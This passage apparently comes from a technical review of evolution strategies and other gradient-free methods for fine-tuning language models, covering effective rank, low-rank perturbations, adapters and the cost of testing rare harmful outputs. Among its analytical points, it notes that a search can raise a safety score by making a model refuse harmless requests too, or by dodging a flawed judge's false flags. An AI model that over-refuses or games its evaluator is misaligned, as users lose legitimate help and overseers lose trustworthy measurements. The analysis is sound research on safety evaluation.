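A higher score could also come from the model giving one kind of answer more often. On the chemistry task, Dufour and colleagues found that output noise raised accuracy partly by making the model choose the most common answer more often. Similarly, on a test made up mostly of harmful requests, a variant that was more likely to start its replies with the opening words of a refusal would score higher, but it would also refuse harmless requests.

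The variant would also have to keep the model's other abilities. If 10% of perturbations improved safety and each of ten other abilities had an independent 50% chance of staying intact, only about 1 perturbation in 10,000 would meet every condition. These numbers are invented, but Gan and Isola's finding that rankings on different tasks are largely unrelated suggests that the odds fall quickly as requirements are added. Voting could help with a yes-or-no decision to refuse, but 50 different free-form replies have no obvious majority.

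Random noise isn't aimed at any particular behavior, so it could also make a model less safe, and scores on ordinary tasks might not show the change. Deliberate tampering with stored weights is a separate danger, so developers need to control access to the files and check that nobody has altered them.

The width of a behaviour's region in weight space may also affect how easily accidental damage removes the behaviour. A wide region is easier to enter by chance and harder to leave, so a safeguard that random noise rarely produces might also be easy for noise to remove. Testers could check this by adding increasing amounts of noise to a model and recording when its refusals and its other abilities begin to fail.

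## What decides the cost as networks grow

Evolution strategies (ES) train language models with about 30 perturbations per update. Classical theory predicts that gradient-free search should fail on such large networks, because a random change is less likely to point in a useful direction as the number of weights grows. ES works partly because most directions in a pretrained model's weight space hardly affect its score. The total compute then depends less on the number of weights than on how the score curves and how much compute each evaluation takes.

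### Random directions in a large space

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split each ES update into a useful part along the true gradient and a sideways part at right angles to it. If the score changes linearly with the weights and evaluations have no noise, the typical lengths are

useful part = α

sideways part = α√((d − 1)/N)

Adding perturbations leaves the useful part unchanged but shrinks the sideways part, because random sideways movements partly cancel. Dividing the useful part by the total length gives the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

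cosine ≈ √(N/(N + d))

| Network | Weights | Cosine with N = 30 | Perturbations needed for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle's controller | 1,185 | 0.16 | 395 |
| Digit-reading network | 3.27 million | 0.0030 | 1.1 million |
| Vision Transformer | 86 million | 0.00059 | 29 million |
| Language model | 7 billion | 0.000065 | 2.3 billion |

With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, the model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit in the useful direction.

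Malladi and colleagues calculate that if the loss could curve as sharply in every direction as in the steepest one, the largest safe learning rate would be N/(d + N − 1) times that of ordinary gradient descent, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of mirrored pairs per step. Training would slow by about the same factor. MeZO uses one pair per step, so a model with 13 billion weights could need 13 billion times as many steps as gradient descent.

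Their actual runs were far shorter. On a model with 350 million weights, they ran MeZO for 100,000 steps and backpropagation for 1,000, a ratio of 100. On a model with 13 billion weights, they ran 20,000 and 625 steps, a ratio of 32, and MeZO came within 1% of backpropagation or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks. They chose these run lengths in advance, so the ratios don't measure the slowdown exactly, but both are far below the classical prediction and they do not grow with the model.

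### Effective rank

As in the earlier model of forgetting, sideways movement does harm only where the score curves downwards, in proportion to the curvature. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the sideways part of one update lowers the score on average by

α²/(2N) · (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

The number of weights matters here only through its effect on the sum of the curvatures. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has a curvature of 10 in 200 directions and zero in the others. The sum is 2,000, the same as for a model with 200 weights and a curvature of 10 in every direction. Dividing the sum by the largest curvature gives the effective rank r, which is 200 for both models.

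Very small curvatures can add up to a large sum. If each of the 7 billion directions had an extra curvature of 0.000001, the sum would rise by 7,000 and the effective rank would rise to about 900. A low effective rank therefore requires most directions to be extremely flat.

Malladi and colleagues proved in 2023 that r can replace d in the bound on training time. Apart from constant factors, zeroth-order descent with N mirrored pairs needs at most r/N + 1 times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. The proof assumes that

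- the loss is smooth, and its curvature near the current weights has an effective rank of at most r
- the gradient stays large enough until the loss is close to its minimum
- the noise from training on small batches of examples shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum.

The last two assumptions are needed only for the total number of steps. The progress guaranteed at each step depends only on the effective rank. A pass rate is not smooth, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

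Measuring the effective rank of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical, so Malladi and colleagues rely on indirect evidence. Earlier studies of smaller networks had found that, after training, the loss curves sharply in only a few directions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) had also found that fine-tuning common pretrained models by adjusting a small set of coordinates can work as well as adjusting every weight. Gan and Isola cite a 2026 result in which 13 adjustable numbers were enough to learn mathematical reasoning tasks.

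Such a low intrinsic dimension shows that a few directions are enough to reach a good solution, which is different from having a low effective rank. ES also needs the remaining directions to be flat, because it moves the weights along all of them.

### Tests of the explanation

Park, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, extended the theory to perturbations of a finite size and required low effective rank only in a smaller neighbourhood of the current weights. They also found that methods that perturb only part of the weight space at each step should converge at similar rates whether that part is random low-rank, sparse or block-shaped, because parts of the same size overlap equally, on average, with the directions in which the loss curves. Their own method perturbs one block of weights at a time. On a model with 13 billion weights,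 it was up to 2.77 times as fast as MeZO because it moved less data through memory at each step, rather than needing fewer steps.

The overlap varies more between blocks than between the other kinds of subset, so engineers who could identify the best blocks might do better than by choosing at random. Fault localisation in controllers and image classifiers has the same aim.

*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses low-dimensional curvature to explain why about 30 perturbations are enough and why, under both ES and GRPO, rewards often rise, peak and then fall when the training settings stay fixed. A simple curved score can show the same rise and fall, because training quickly improves the weights along the steepest directions while random movement along gentler ones does damage that builds up slowly. Cognizant's public summary of the work,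 *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), adds that larger models have a lower effective curvature dimension, which would make them easier to search than their size suggests.

Hoy and colleagues used the random-walk formula for weight drift to estimate the share of directions that behave as if flat. They got 96.4% for a Qwen model and 102.4% for a Llama model. A share above 100% is impossible, so the method has an error of at least a few per cent. For the Qwen model, the remaining 3.6% is about 145 million directions. The test supports the idea that most directions are nearly flat, but it can't distinguish an effective rank of 200 from one of many millions.

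To test the effect of population size more directly, Dailey and colleagues took checkpoints from an ES run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sudoku and calculated 30 independent updates for each population size. The average gain per update rose with the population but levelled off at about 30 perturbations, while the updates kept getting shorter. This matches their formula, in which extra perturbations only reduce the damage from sideways movement and stop helping once that damage is small.

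They also found that ES can improve a model even when every perturbed copy scores worse than the original. This happened through much of training on Sudoku and Countdown. All the perturbations have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers the copies' scores by similar amounts, and the remaining differences show which directions are better. Smaller perturbations produced some copies that beat the original, but training made less progress because random changes in which problems a copy solved hid the real differences between directions.

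A greedy search would reject all of these worse copies and stop, and simulated annealing would reject most of them once its temperature was low. This suggests that, in large networks, a rule against regressions should apply to the combined update, not to each perturbed copy.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that ES over all the weights is ineffective and unstable for language models because random directions are almost perpendicular to the useful ones. It instead searches a small space built from descent directions. Near-perpendicular directions do make ES inefficient, but they alone do not make it fail. The 7-billion-weight models in Dailey and colleagues' experiments improved steadily despite a cosine of about 0.000065.

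### Low-rank perturbations

Testing many perturbed copies of a large model is slow even when few directions matter. Each copy has different weights, so a graphics processor must carry out a separate set of matrix multiplications for each. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, published in November 2025, introduced a method named EGGROLL that avoids most of this work. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, it builds the noise from two thin matrices:

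E = ABᵀ/√k

A is an m × k matrix and B is an n × k matrix, both with random entries. The rank of the perturbation, k, can be as low as 1. A full 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, or 34 megabytes at two bytes each. With k = 1, EGGROLL needs only 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes.

ES can already avoid storing its noise by regenerating it from seeds, so the larger benefit is speed. For an input x, the perturbed layer computes

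(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√k) · A(Bᵀx)

The processor can calculate Wx for all the copies in one batch and then add a small correction for each. For billion-weight models and large populations, this made training over a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES. Training reached up to 91% of the speed at which the unperturbed model generates answers in batches.

Although each perturbation has low rank, an update that combines thousands of them can have full rank. Given the same time on one graphics processor, EGGROLL trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35% accuracy on the Countdown puzzle, compared with 23% for GRPO. EGGROLL's lower memory use helped, because the processor could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with only 64 under GRPO. The model was RWKV-7, a recurrent design that suits large batches better than a Transformer does. On Qwen Transformers, EGGROLL performed about as well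 as GRPO.

In September 2026, Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how much accuracy the thin matrices lose. For a locally linear score, the variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to

mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/k

Full-rank noise gives only mn + 1. With k = 1, the last term adds 0.098% for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and 12.7% for a 32-by-32 layer, the size of the largest in the underwater vehicle's controller. The approximation is therefore more accurate for large matrices, where the savings are also greatest.

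Low rank can also bias the average update. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a score for which rank-one EGGROLL moves away from a maximum, even though its perturbations have the right average strength in every direction. In tests on parts of a Qwen3 model, however, the average update pointed almost the same way as the true gradient at every rank. Raising the rank from 1 to 8 gave no reproducible improvement in training and took 12% to 25% longer. The size of the noise, σ, mattered much more. Increasing it from 0.001 to 0.004 reduced the average reward by 70% to 100% on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights.

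LOO-ROLL, an improved version of EGGROLL, tests each direction once instead of in a mirrored pair and compares the resulting score with the average score of the other copies. It can therefore test twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations, which halves the squared error of the estimate. In the same running time as EGGROLL, it raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-weight model from 71.2% to 79.1% on GSM8K and from 44.7% to 52.8% on MATH-500.

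These gains came from making more updates. When both methods used the same number of updates and evaluations, 13 of the 14 comparisons showed no clear difference, even though LOO-ROLL's estimates had half the squared error. This agrees with Dailey and colleagues' finding that reducing sideways noise eventually brings little further benefit.

### Searching fewer numbers

Adapters reduce the number of values the search must adjust. A LoRA adapter freezes the original matrix W and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to it. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable values, 256 times fewer than the full matrix. EGGROLL also builds its temporary noise from a product of two small matrices, but its updates accumulate in the full matrix.

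Malladi and colleagues applied MeZO to all the weights, to LoRA adapters and to prefixes, which are trainable vectors placed before the model's input. For a model with 66 billion weights, the adapters have about 19 million adjustable numbers and the prefixes about 6 million. All three versions converged at similar rates, although classical theory predicts that the smaller searches should be thousands of times as fast. This is some of the best evidence that the number of adjustable values, d, does not determine how many steps the search needs near a pretrained model. Adapters are still useful because they are easy to store and remove, and they leave the original weights unchanged.

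Engineers can shrink the search further by first using gradients to find the directions to search. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes a method by Korotyshova and colleagues that trains adapters on example answers, splits each adapter into fixed directions and evolves only the strength of each direction. The method performed about as well as GRPO on mathematics and took much less time.

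Another option is to train several models for different goals and search only for the best way to mix them. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for helpfulness and another for safety on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. A small gating network uses the model's internal signals at each layer to set how much of each adapter to use. An evolutionary algorithm changes only the gating network, which has about a million weights, and keeps a set of versions that balance helpfulness and safety differently.

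Kong and colleagues scored the results with separate models for helpfulness and safety. Their method averaged 0.78 out of 1 across many possible weightings of the two scores, the highest among the methods that let users adjust the balance. Their example below shows the replies to a request for help hacking a computer network.

| Preference | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
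| Helpfulness only | 0.91 | 0.18 | gives advice on the attack |
| Equal weight | 0.65 | 0.74 | refuses and suggests legitimate security resources |
| Safety only | 0.30 | 0.79 | refuses without further help |

Searching for a mixture of adapters can't create a safe behaviour that none of them has learned. Anyone who controls the preference setting can choose the unsafe version. Kong and colleagues report that training the gating network by gradient descent worked much worse, but those results come from a different method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of evolutionary search.

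Even with so few weights to search, they name the time and computing needed to score the models' answers as the main bottleneck.

### The price of telling two candidates apart

The total cost of a search is roughly

updates × candidates per update × tests per candidate × cost of one test

Effective rank influences how many updates and candidates the search needs. Network size affects how much compute a test takes, but often less than the rest of the evaluation does. The underwater vehicle's controller has only 1,185 weights, yet one verification pass took at least 130 processor-hours. The number of tests per candidate depends on how rare the failure is and how small an improvement the search has to detect.

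Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 requests, and a candidate repair halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each model. For rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, n is about 47,000. A person who took one minute to judge each answer would need almost 800 hours per candidate. The car simulations used to test industrial controllers took about 3.1 seconds each, so 47,000 of them would take about 40 hours, even for a network with a few hundred weights.

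With only 200 random requests per model, the two models would have the same number of failures about 76% of the time. The better model would have fewer failures 17% of the time, and the worse one would have fewer 8% of the time.

ES does not have to rank every pair of candidates correctly, because it averages over many of them. In Dailey and colleagues' model with a linear score, evaluation noise reduces the useful part of an update to

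α · s/√(s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the candidates' true scores and e is the typical error in measuring one. If the candidates' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.0001, and each candidate answers 200 random requests, e is about 0.0022. The useful part falls to 4.5% of its noise-free length, so the search needs about 22 times as many updates for the same progress. The sideways drift does not shrink, and its squared length also grows 22-fold, which increases the risk of damaging other abilities.

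Using 47,000 requests per candidate would preserve 56% of the useful part, but the search would need about 18 times as many answers in total to make the same progress as with 200 requests. Small tests therefore reduce the total number of answers ES needs, but they cause much more drift.

A pass-or-fail score can also leave the search without a usable signal when the population is small. Cho and Han describe a threshold below which almost no pair of perturbed models gives such a signal, and this threshold depends on how coarse the reward is. In the example above, two copies that each answered 200 random requests would tie about 70% of the time if both still failed on one request in 1,000. A graded score, such as the probability of a harmful reply, could distinguish models with the same number of failures.

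The comparison takes far fewer answers if testers first collect requests that trigger the failure. If the original model fails on half of them and the repair lowers this to a quarter, the formula gives only 55 answers per candidate. Finding 100 failures among random requests would take about 100,000 answers, but testers would do this only once. The collected requests may miss other forms of the failure, so testers still need to check the final model on fresh, random requests. About 3,000 answers without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

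The judge's errors can matter more than the sample size. If one answer in 1,000 is a real failure and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a sample of 1,000 will produce about ten false flags and one real failure. The search could then raise its score mainly by avoiding wording that triggers false flags. Testing more answers would not correct this, because the judge would keep making the same errors.

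### What pretraining contributes

Malladi and colleagues explain MeZO's success by assuming that pretraining has already taught the model much of what the new task requires. In their preliminary experiments, MeZO worked only when they phrased each task as a text prompt, which made the task resemble pretraining. Safety training may resemble pretraining less than answering a question or classifying a review does. None of these studies measured the effective rank of a safety score.

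Training a language model from scratch shows how much pretraining helps. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports training a small recurrent network with integer weights this way, using populations from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2, comparable to MeZO's single pair, did much worse than larger ones on the same data. The network trained with the largest population beat a Transformer of similar dimensions trained by plain gradient descent, with a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, but its training took about 180 times as many processor-hours.

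ES can train small networks without pretraining. Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier with 60,000 weights from scratch, using only 16 perturbations per update. EGGROLL also trained networks with three layers of 256 units from scratch on 16 control and game tasks. It matched ordinary ES on seven tasks, beat it on seven and did worse on two.

For a controller with about a thousand weights, the effective rank can't exceed a thousand, so the search remains manageable even if every direction matters. A specialised network with millions of weights has no such low limit and lacks the broad pretraining of a language model, so gradient-free search could be harder on it than on a language model a thousand times its size. Before starting a long run, engineers could measure the gain from single updates at several population sizes, as Dailey and colleagues did, to see how many perturbations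 their own network and safety score need.
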